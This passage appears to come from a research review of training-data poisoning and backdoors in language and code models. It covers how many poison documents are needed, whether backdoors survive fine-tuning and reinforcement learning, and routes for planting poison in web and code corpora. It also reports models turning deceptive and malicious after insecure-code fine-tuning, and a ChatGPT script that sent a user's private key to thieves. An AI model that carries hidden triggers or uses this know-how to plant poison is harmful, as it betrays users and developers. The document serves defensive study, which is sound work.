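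A model can also learn a rule for producing the payload. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a small model that answers factual questions, such as naming a country's capital. When the trigger is present, the model agrees with whatever answer the user suggests, even if it is wrong. A successful backdoor works almost every time, while accuracy without the trigger stays at about 88%. The model can produce wrong answers that nobody planted, because it takes them from the user's question. *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) showed that a code model can suggest insecure text that does not appear verbatim in the planted data. Poison can even state the rule in prose, and in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) this worked better than examples of the behaviour.

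Some poisoning has no trigger and instead shifts the model's general behaviour. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), researchers poisoned the user feedback that a model learned from, so that it favoured an insecure way of writing code. The model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60% of open-ended tasks, even though a secure version would have been just as short and worked as well. Its score on a test of general knowledge stayed at about 70%.

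The shift can also extend beyond code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code that the requests had not asked for. The models went on to give malicious advice and act deceptively in situations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not change this way, nor did models trained on insecure code requested as teaching material. The change therefore depended on the requests as well as the insecure code.

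## How many planted documents does it take?

Training corpora keep growing, which makes poisoning harder if an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough. With a fixed share, a corpus 20 times larger takes 20 times as much poison. Two studies from October 2025 seem to disagree on which is true. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough whatever the size of the corpus. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found that a model remembers the same text less well when the training corpus is larger. Both studies used general text, not code.

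### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" after the study that recommended it as the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poison documents into each corpus at random positions, and ran every combination three times.

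The poison was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 50 means, on average, each token is as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which is roughly where the text becomes noticeably worse.

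With 250 poison documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion.

These results show that the attack does not need a constant share of the training data. The smallest model needed more than 100 planted documents, so if only the share mattered, the largest would have needed more than 2,100, but 250 were enough. The number needed may still have grown with model size. It was between 100 and 250 for every model, so it could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 without changing any of these outcomes. The training curves suggest that it grew by less, because in the runs with 500 documents the backdoor took hold at about the same stage in every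 model.

Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might cancel out the effect of a larger corpus. The runs with half and twice the usual text separate these effects, because they vary the amount of clean data fourfold without changing the model's size. The attack was about equally effective in all of them.

The researchers then tried a different backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained version of Pythia-6.9B on mixtures with 0.1% to 5% poison. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into batches, the groups of examples processed before each adjustment of the model's parameters. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the pattern.

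They found the same in fine-tuning, where they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate, and tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. However, the extra clean examples were all harmless requests. The training data also contained harmful requests without the trigger, which the model was supposed to refuse, but the researchers always matched their number to the number of poisoned examples, so they didn't test whether adding more of them would change the result.

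### A larger corpus weakens memorisation

Wei and colleagues built their Hubble models to measure memorisation under controlled conditions. The eight main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. For each combination of model size and token count, the researchers trained one model on the plain corpus and another on the same corpus with extra texts inserted. The inserted texts included passages from books and Wikipedia, short biographies, chat logs and questions from standard tests.

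The researchers inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number at random. This makes the comparison much cleaner than in studies of existing models, where the texts with many copies may also be the easiest to predict. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, to keep the counts accurate.

On nearly every test, memorisation increased with the number of copies, but more slowly in the models trained on 500 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus. The models with 8 billion parameters needed fewer copies to memorise text than those with 1 billion, which fits the earlier results on model size.

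The table covers the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus. Each score is the chance that the model has a lower loss on a text inserted the listed number of times than on a similar text left out of the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
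| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even in the larger corpus, 64 copies were enough to identify an inserted text almost perfectly from the loss. The inserted texts averaged about 98 tokens, so 64 copies of one text made up roughly 0.000001% of the corpus.

A model's loss on a text can fall without the model being able to recite it. When the larger model was trained on only 100 billion tokens, its loss on Wikipedia passages was measurably lower after 4 copies, but exact reproduction did not increase until 16 copies.

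### Do the two results conflict?

The results conflict in at least one comparison. With model size held constant, Souly and colleagues varied the corpus size fourfold and saw little effect, while Wei and colleagues varied it fivefold and saw weaker memorisation. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, but the explanations below are inferences, since neither group ran the other's test on its own models.

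One possible explanation is that 250 documents are too many for the effect of dilution to show. In the Hubble table, the scores reach their maximum by 64 copies, so a modest weakening would not be visible beyond that point. Souly and colleagues' attacks also exceeded their threshold by a wide margin. If dilution raised the number of documents needed from 120 to 180, for example, their tests with 100, 250 and 500 documents would have given the same outcomes.

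The models also had to learn different things. To recite a passage, a model must reproduce dozens of exact tokens, whereas the gibberish attack only requires it to learn one short rule that every poison document repeats. Almost any nonsense also counts as a success. A model should need fewer exposures to learn such a rule, and the rule may be harder to dilute.

Repeating a rule in different words can work at least as well as repeating the same text. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies. At high numbers of repetitions, the larger of these models was better at supplying personal details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. But they trained these models on only 100 billion tokens, so they did not test whether a larger corpus also weakens this kind of learning.

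The trigger's rarity may also matter. If a phrase appears only in the planted documents, adding clean text gives the model no competing continuations for it. In the counting table from the previous section, the poisoned share of that phrase's row would stay at 100% however many other rows the table had. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the opening of an artificial biography is also close to unique, yet dilution still weakened memorisation of the personal information. A larger corpus puts more training between copies, so the model may forget some of the text before seeing it again. Perhaps it retains a simple rule better than a list of personal details.

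Training length probably explains less. Souly and colleagues trained their models on between 0.5 and 2 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. The larger Hubble models received about 0.7 and 3.7 times the optimal amount, which partly overlaps with that range, and the smaller ones received about 4 and 22 times. Dilution might begin to matter only in long training runs, but neither study tested the same rule across the full range of training lengths. Many commercial models fall outside that range. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, around 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model with 8 billion parameters.

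### Later tests of number and share

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) can be used to compare the effects of the number of planted texts and their share of the training data, for a different kind of poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as one car maker over another. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how often each model assigned a statement a higher probability when it favoured the promoted company.

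Since the larger models had larger corpora, the same share meant more poison. Some pairs of runs therefore had nearly the same amount of poison but shares that differed by a factor of ten:

| Poison tokens | Model | Share of corpus | Increase in preference for the planted company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million parameters | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
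| 2.6 million | 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million parameters | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

Graf and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it supports the view that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the corpus. The planted companies were real ones that the corpus mentions elsewhere, so the result does not depend on a rare trigger. But the comparison has the same weakness as the main one by Souly and colleagues. The model with the larger corpus was also the larger model, and its greater ability to learn may have made up for the dilution. These figures are from before post-training, which removed much of the effect.

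Fine-tuning experiments show that the kind of clean data matters too. Clarke and colleagues, who found that clean examples can strengthen a backdoor, also varied the poisoned share of a fixed total of 30,000 examples. The model answered in German most often, 58.7% of the time, when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and never when all of them were. In another test, they trained a model on outdated bird names. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, the model wrote like someone from the 19th century in 77.3% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. With only 100 poisoned examples in the same total, the rate fell to 7.7%. Adding clean data to the 600 poisoned examples had raised the rate, so a low poisoned share was not an obstacle in itself, but the model did need enough poisoned examples.

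Clean examples that contain the trigger weaken the unwanted behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports a test that replaced up to half of the unwanted responses to a particular prompt in the training data with clean ones. The unwanted behaviour became weaker under that prompt in every setup. Because the replacement reduced both the number of bad examples and their share, the test can't show which mattered. But the result is consistent with the counting example, in which clean files compete with planted ones only where they share the same context.

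*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of secrets planted in fine-tuning data, found that where the copies appeared and how far apart they were could change the result even when the number of copies stayed the same.

A poisoner who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data, the relative increase was approximately

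$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. This kind of poisoning takes larger shares than a backdoor does, because it has to affect the model's predictions on ordinary text. The researchers compared poisoned and clean models trained on equal numbers of tokens, so here too, number and share rose together.

### Half a million tokens and a much weaker attack

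*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a far more demanding attack, which aimed to make a finished agent issue one particular harmful command. At the lowest share in the main series, 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, the poison was 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents. That is slightly more text than the 420,000 tokens that succeeded in the gibberish attack, spread over ten times as many documents. The share is also about three times what was enough for the model with 13 billion parameters.

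Yet the backdoor barely worked. The researchers gave the agent 1,000 prompts with the trigger and had it answer each one 32 times. The command appeared in at least one answer for 1.4% of the prompts, and in 0.07% of all answers.

The two attacks differ in too many ways for this to contradict the 250-document result:

- **Output.** The agent has to produce a working command that includes a specific address, whereas the gibberish attack accepts almost any nonsense.
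- **Time of the test.** The agent went through several rounds of clean post-training before the final test. Souly and colleagues tested their models straight after the main training run.
- **Format.** The poison was ordinary prose, and the model had to apply it in a chat format that the poison never used.

The researchers also ran tests with fixed numbers of documents and corpora that grew with the model, much as Souly and colleagues had done. The table shows how often the command appeared at least once in 32 tries when the trigger was a rare string:

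| Documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With another trigger, a type of file path, 250 documents failed at all three model sizes, so 250 is not a universal threshold. The other rows don't settle the dispute, because neither the number of documents nor their share explains why 50,000 documents worked so much better in the middle column. Each figure comes from a single training run, and results varied widely between runs. Three runs of the largest model with 0.1% poison and the same trigger gave results from 3.8% to 20.0%.

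### What this implies for code

None of these experiments varied the number of poison documents in a corpus of code. The agent produced a command, but it was trained mainly on web text. Schuster and colleagues did poison code models, but their corpus was tiny by today's standards.

An insecure code suggestion may be a single token, so it should be easier to learn than a long command. But as in the counting example, a common context takes more planted files than a narrow one. The amount of unpoisoned code for a common task, such as encrypting a file, also grows with the corpus, so the share of planted files should matter there. A fixed number may be enough for a context that appears in only a few files. These are inferences from the counting example and the experiments on general text, and they still need testing on code.

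### Could the documents reach a code corpus?

Souly and colleagues put the poison into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get it past whoever collects and filters the data.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that poisoning was feasible for some datasets. They examined ten image collections distributed as lists of web addresses, so each user had to download the images again. Some of the addresses had expired, and anyone who bought them could have changed what later users received. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections, which is 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million. They also showed that someone could edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy was made, and the copy would keep the edit even if moderators soon removed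 it from the site.

The researchers warned the people who maintained the ten datasets, and the maintainers of six added checks that reveal whether a file has changed since it was first collected. In 2023, the researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind.

Code corpora are less exposed to the trick with expired addresses. The Software Heritage archive behind The Stack v2, for instance, keeps its own copies. But a poisoner hardly needs the trick, because anyone can publish code on GitHub. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, the developers of the first version of The Stack accepted only code with a permissive licence and removed exact and near-exact duplicates. A licence is no evidence that code is safe, and the code's owner chooses it. Removing duplicates stops 250 copies of one file from counting as 250 documents. In The Stack v2, 420,000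 tokens would be 0.00005% of the total of about 900 billion.

Current filters do little to separate harmful code from ordinary code. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested them on code from Poison Fountain, a project that offers faulty material for AI companies' crawlers to collect. The filters for StarCoder2 accepted 93.6% of this code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub and 95.3% of The Stack. Of the faulty code, 99.7% was syntactically valid, so a syntax check would catch almost none of it. The test covered only filtering after collection, not how much of this code ends up in a real training set or whether it changes a model's suggestions.

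Planting documents in general web text is harder. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would end up in training data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the test comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The product is about 0.13%, so a poisoner would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

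Their estimate has some weaknesses. They simulated the comments instead of posting them on real websites, where spam protection might have stopped many. They also tested only one set of filters. And their comments were readable questions and answers of about 38 words, while the figure of 250 comes from much longer documents full of gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, and in Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

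Developers of code models can also select repositories by reputation, as Schuster and colleagues did when they trained on popular ones. But people can fake popularity. *MalTotal* (2026) looked for malicious code on GitHub by searching a list of repositories with suspicious popularity signals, because these were especially likely to host malicious code or scams.

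## Does a planted pattern survive later training?

Developers rarely release a model straight after its main training run. At that point it can continue a file, but it doesn't reliably follow requests or use tools, so they train it further on more carefully chosen data. Someone who plants code on the public web usually can't add to this later data, so the planted pattern can affect the finished assistant only if it survives the further training.

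### From the main run to an assistant

Many developers start with midtraining, which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a smaller, better selection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example requests with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request and trains the model to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and receives a score for each, for instance from a program that tests the code.

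Every later training stage changes the parameters that hold the planted pattern, so any stage could damage it by accident. Removing it reliably is harder, because the new data would have to contradict it. In the counting example, a clean file weakened the pattern only if it contained the poisoned context, and fine-tuning data is unlikely to contain a trigger that the developer doesn't know about.

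Reinforcement learning has a blind spot of its own. A common form of it adjusts the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a fixed copy from before this stage, and $r$ is the score for answer $y$ to request $x$. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Only answers that the model writes during training receive a score. If the trigger never comes up, the payload doesn't appear and so never receives a low score. The KL term also limits how far the model can drift from the copy, which has the backdoor.

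### Clean training on a poisoned model

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested the whole sequence. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 short documents, which is far more than the small doses in the previous section. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of the open Qwen3 models, and then turned each into an agent that writes terminal commands.

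All the later training data was clean: about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 pairs of answers for preference training, and 200 terminal tasks for reinforcement learning. The researchers then checked whether the trigger made the agent issue a harmful command.

The experiments used two triggers. The "natural" one was a type of file path that could appear in a user's own request, tested with paths that were not in the poison. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table shows how often the command appeared in at least one of 32 answers to the same prompt, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the share of all answers from the finished agent that contained the command.

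| Trigger | Parameters | After the main run | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Share of all final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Natural | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Natural | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
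| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The models may have learned more in the main run than the low rates after it suggest, because the test prompts used the finished agent's chat format, which the models had not yet seen. Fine-tuning taught them the format, and the backdoor appeared with it. One of the three largest models trained for the natural trigger already produced the command for 85% of prompts before fine-tuning, while the other two did so for less than 5%. Because this test could not measure the backdoor's full strength before fine-tuning, the experiment shows how much of it remained afterwards but not how much fine-tuning removed.

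Preference training hardly changed the rates, but it was very light. It took 25 minutes for the largest model and made about 220 adjustments to the parameters. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was a thousandth of the main run's peak. The training data covered safe conversation, not commands. All the post-training together used about 6% as much processor time as the main run. A company that uses much more computing power for reinforcement learning might disturb a backdoor more.

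The rates rose with model size, although every model saw the same amount of clean text and poison. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association during post-training, but larger models may also have learned the association better in the first place. Rates also varied widely between runs. With the natural trigger, the final rate ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% for the smallest model and from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle one. Only the largest model had a consistently high rate, at 87.9% to 96.7%.

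The control tests leave little doubt that the poison was responsible. Models that went through the same stages without poison never produced the command, with or without the trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of 300 ordinary requests. On copies of the rare-string prompts without the trigger, it appeared in at most 0.06% of answers.

Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the backdoor either. Before post-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, they wrote exactly the expected command for 11.5% of ordinary requests, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

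### What 32 attempts do to the figures

The researchers counted success over 32 answers because a deployed agent may encounter a trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs it to work only once. For a single user making a single request, the last column of the table is the better guide. In that column, the middle model's rate with the natural trigger falls from 51.9% to 10.9%, and the largest model's rate with the rare string falls from 10.5% to 1.8%.

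The two measures together also show how unevenly the backdoor works. If every answer from the middle model had the same 10.9% chance of containing the command, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 would be

$$1-(1-0.109)^{32}\approx 97.5\%$$

The actual share was only 51.9%. Differences between the three runs explain some but not all of the gap. The backdoor must have worked often on some prompts and rarely or never on others, so a developer who tests a model with a few triggered prompts could easily miss it.

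### Why a rule lasted better than examples

The poison behind these figures was ordinary prose that stated the rule connecting the trigger to the command. The researchers also tried sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, but these worked far less well. For the largest model, the final rate over 32 answers was 3.2% with the natural trigger and 0.0% with the rare string.

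They suggest that sample conversations teach the model a way of replying, and that fine-tuning on clean conversations then overwrites it. Prose teaches the model something more like a fact about what to do in a situation. Clean fine-tuning shows the model how to use its tools without contradicting that fact, so the model can then act on it in a format that the poison never used.

The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. The sample conversations used the chat formats of other models, so the pattern may have stayed tied to those formats instead of being overwritten. Rates for this kind of poison were also close to zero after the main run, which fits either explanation. The prose documents also varied more in style, which may have helped the model generalise.

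Every experiment used a fixed piece of text as the payload. A poisoned code-suggestion model could instead add a subtle flaw suited to each program it edits, and the researchers leave open whether this behaviour would last as well through later training.

### Fading under clean training

In other experiments, planted or memorised text faded. Souly and colleagues took versions of Pythia-6.9B whose language-switching backdoor worked almost every time and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, roughly 1% of Pythia's full training run. The attack success rate fell slowly. Its rate of decline depended on the density of poison in the earlier training, but not in any simple way. One version's backdoor weakened faster than another's at first, but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues compared only three versions and draw no general rule.

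The Hubble experiments show a much longer decline. Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and inserted their test passages during only one half or one quarter of the run. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not retained them. Versions saved during training show that the model had memorised the passages, then lost them after they stopped appearing in the training data. When the passages appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run.

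This agrees with the earlier paper *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski et al., 2022), which found that image, speech and language models gradually lose the details of examples they have not seen recently. Privacy attacks that try to tell whether an example was in the training data worked less well on examples from early in training. A model can in principle retain an example forever, but ordinary training did not have that effect in these experiments.

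One likely reason the terminal agents kept their backdoors is timing. Their poison was scattered at random through the whole main run, so training included it until the end. The clean training that followed was also short. Five passes through the fine-tuning data would have come to about 3 billion tokens even if every example had been as long as the software allowed. In the Hubble run that forgot its passages, 75 billion tokens of training followed the last insertion, which came a quarter of the way through.

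Wei and colleagues also studied a different kind of learning, because they inserted ordinary texts and test questions rather than a rule with a trigger. They ran the timing experiment only on their smaller models, so larger ones might forget more slowly.

Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training. For poisoning, their result suggests that developers should check midtraining data especially carefully, because it comes late and the model has little training left in which to forget it. JetBrains, for example, was still training Mellum 2 on source-code files in the model's last phase. Nobody has yet measured whether a planted code pattern lasts longer when it enters at that stage.

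### Memorised code after post-training

Post-training affects copied code as well as planted patterns. Pappu and colleagues followed code examples through three stages of preference training: fine-tuning a code-completion model, training a separate reward model on preferences between completions, and reinforcement learning using the reward model's scores.

Most examples that the completion model memorised during fine-tuning were still memorised at the end of training. But the model was much less likely to memorise examples used in the other two stages than it would have been after direct fine-tuning on them. This is probably because those completions are used only to train the reward model to score them. The completion model is trained on the scores for its own output, not to predict the original text.

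Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Pappu and colleagues found that one such method made the model more likely to reproduce its training data than reinforcement learning did. These methods train the model on the preferred text itself, as fine-tuning does. The effect of preference training on memorisation therefore depends on the method.

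Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce less of what it learned in the main run. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested StarCoder2-15B on training snippets they identified as extractable. The model reproduced 54.9% of them before fine-tuning and 23.5% afterwards. Licence texts were among the content it was most likely to memorise, and the most likely to disappear after fine-tuning. Smaller models became more likely than larger ones to reveal the fine-tuning data.

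A drop in verbatim reproduction is poor evidence that fine-tuning has removed a short planted payload. Fine-tuning might lower the probability of the right token from 0.99 to 0.97 at each step. At a temperature of 1, the chance of sampling an exact 50-token copy would then fall from 61% to 22%, but the chance of sampling a one-token payload would fall only from 99% to 97%.

### Forgotten or only hidden?

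A model may also stop showing a behaviour without losing the ability behind it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found a prompt that made ChatGPT drop its usual conversational style and emit training data at 150 times the normal rate. Post-training had made copying rare in ordinary use, but much of the memorised text remained in the model.

Backdoors can hide in a similar way. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code in one stated situation and exploitable code in another. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs that bring out the bad behaviour) did not reliably remove such backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites this result as a reason to develop ways of scanning models for backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues could train the models directly on the unwanted behaviour,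 an advantage that someone who can only publish web pages does not have.

Other kinds of later training do remove many backdoors. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B agents that worked nearly every time. They then fine-tuned each agent on a second trigger with a different response, as a defender might do without knowing the original trigger. Across 115 experiments, this had four outcomes for the original backdoor:

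| Outcome | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | About 56% |
| Rerouted, so that the old trigger set off the new response | About 19% |
| Survived in full | About 15% |
| Partly survived | About 10% |

When both triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names, the original backdoor never survived in full. The old trigger either stopped working or set off the new response. Installing up to four backdoors together made them harder to remove, and the second training erased only about 36% of them.

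The researchers next trained the agents to ignore the second trigger and do the user's task. This brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 tests. In another version, the agent learned to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action. It stopped carrying out the action but still recognised the trigger every time.

Traces of the original trigger also remained in the agents' middle layers after the harmful behaviour had gone. It is unclear whether these traces matter. They do no harm if they don't affect the output, but further training might build on them. The results also don't show what ordinary clean fine-tuning would do, because Huang and colleagues chose training data that taught a competing response to a trigger, and most fine-tuning data for a coding assistant doesn't do this.

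### Poison that enters during post-training

Poison added after the main training run doesn't have to survive it. Developers use fine-tuning data from outside contractors and public collections, and many start from a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. Microsoft security researchers warned in their report *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

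*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from the same month, measures one form of this threat, in which an attacker fine-tunes an open model on poisoned data and publishes the result. Three contributors to the Microsoft report also co-wrote this paper. The researchers tested two open models in three of the software systems that connect a coding model to its tools and carry out its actions. The attack success rate reached 96.2%.

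The poisoned fine-tuning made the models worse at programming, which might have warned potential users. A short round of reinforcement learning then restored most or all of the lost performance without removing the backdoor. Some of the poisoned models even scored higher than the original on standard benchmarks, which would give people a reason to download them.

Unlike in the terminal-agent test, the attacker here controlled the reinforcement learning as well as the fine-tuning. The test shows that a model can improve at coding while keeping a backdoor, but not that the backdoor would survive if an unsuspecting developer trained the model further. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, also from 2026, studies that case in software-engineering agents, tracking backdoors already in a base model as a developer applies fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

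The attacker also needs much more access than someone who publishes poisoned code and waits for a company to collect it. But a user who downloads a finished model has no later training that might remove a backdoor, and cannot read the model's parameters the way a programmer reads source code. Syros and colleagues point out that there is still no established way to certify that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

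## Has harmful training data already reappeared in real coding assistants?

Researchers planted the backdoors studied in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* and similar experiments. In November 2024, a theft seemed to show that harmful training data had also reached an ordinary ChatGPT user.

### A stolen wallet

*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) retells the case from the chat history that the victim published. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who compared memorisation across model families.) A cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for a script that would buy a certain token. ChatGPT first wrote one for Ethereum, and the trader replied that the token was on a different blockchain, Solana. The second script used a legitimate Solana library and left the trader to fill in the trading platform. The trader then asked for a script that bought from Pump.fun,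 a popular platform, and ChatGPT wrote code that sent the wallet's private key, the secret that gives full control of the wallet, to an outside web address.

The code didn't run at first because of syntax errors, so the trader worked through several rounds of corrections with ChatGPT and then ran the final version. Within 30 minutes, someone had emptied the trader's main wallet of about $2,500. heise online's *ChatGPT* quotes the trader as saying that it is easy to make mistakes in a hurry. Azuma (2024) reported in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet* that the suspected thief's wallet had taken in more than $100,000, so there were probably other victims.

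Pump.fun had no official interface for trading by program, so ChatGPT had no official address to suggest. The scam's documentation offered exactly what the trader had asked for, in nearly the same words, and the scammers had spread it across GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium. The code required the trader's private key, which was a clear warning sign that the trader missed. A legitimate service never asks for this key, because the user's own computer can sign each transaction and send only the signature.

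The evidence in this case points more towards a live web search than malicious training data. According to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, the trader's screenshot shows a "sources" section, which suggests that ChatGPT had searched the web before answering. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, called the case "AI poisoning", and Chen and colleagues also present it as malicious training data causing real harm.

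The dates also fit the search explanation. According to Yu Xian, the scam's domain was only two months old at the time of the theft. Chen and colleagues list October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, so if the trader was using GPT-4o, that data ended about 11 months before the domain existed. OpenAI could have added newer material in post-training, but the search explanation doesn't require that assumption.

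### From scam pages to programming requests

Chen and colleagues went on to test whether models produce scam addresses without any web search. Their method had four steps:

1. They took two public lists of known scam sites, with 187,555 and 119,828 addresses, and collected the text of the 28,570 pages that were still online and readable.
2. Three language models read the pages and wrote 265,114 programming requests based on them.
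3. Four models wrote code for each request: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3. Their training data ended between October 2023 and August 2024.
4. A program extracted every web address from the code and submitted it to three services that detect malicious sites. The researchers counted the code as malicious if any of the services flagged an address in it.

On average, 4.24% of the generated programs contained a flagged address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the request and which wrote the code. Requests from GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate with all four code-writing models. These tests used a temperature of zero, which is close to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.8, the OpenAI models still produced flagged addresses in 4.19% to 5.09% of programs.

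The detection services can make mistakes. A legitimate site may stay on a blocklist after its owner has recovered it from hackers, and a new scam may not be on any list yet. Chen and colleagues used three services from different companies to reduce such errors, although treating a site as malicious when any one service flags it catches more scams but also causes more false alarms.

Even the 4.24% is not a rate for everyday programming, because the researchers told the request-writing models to produce prompts that would lead a language model to a specific scam page, using several of the page's keywords. Most programming requests are unrelated to any scam, and many need no web address.

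### Prompts chosen because they had worked

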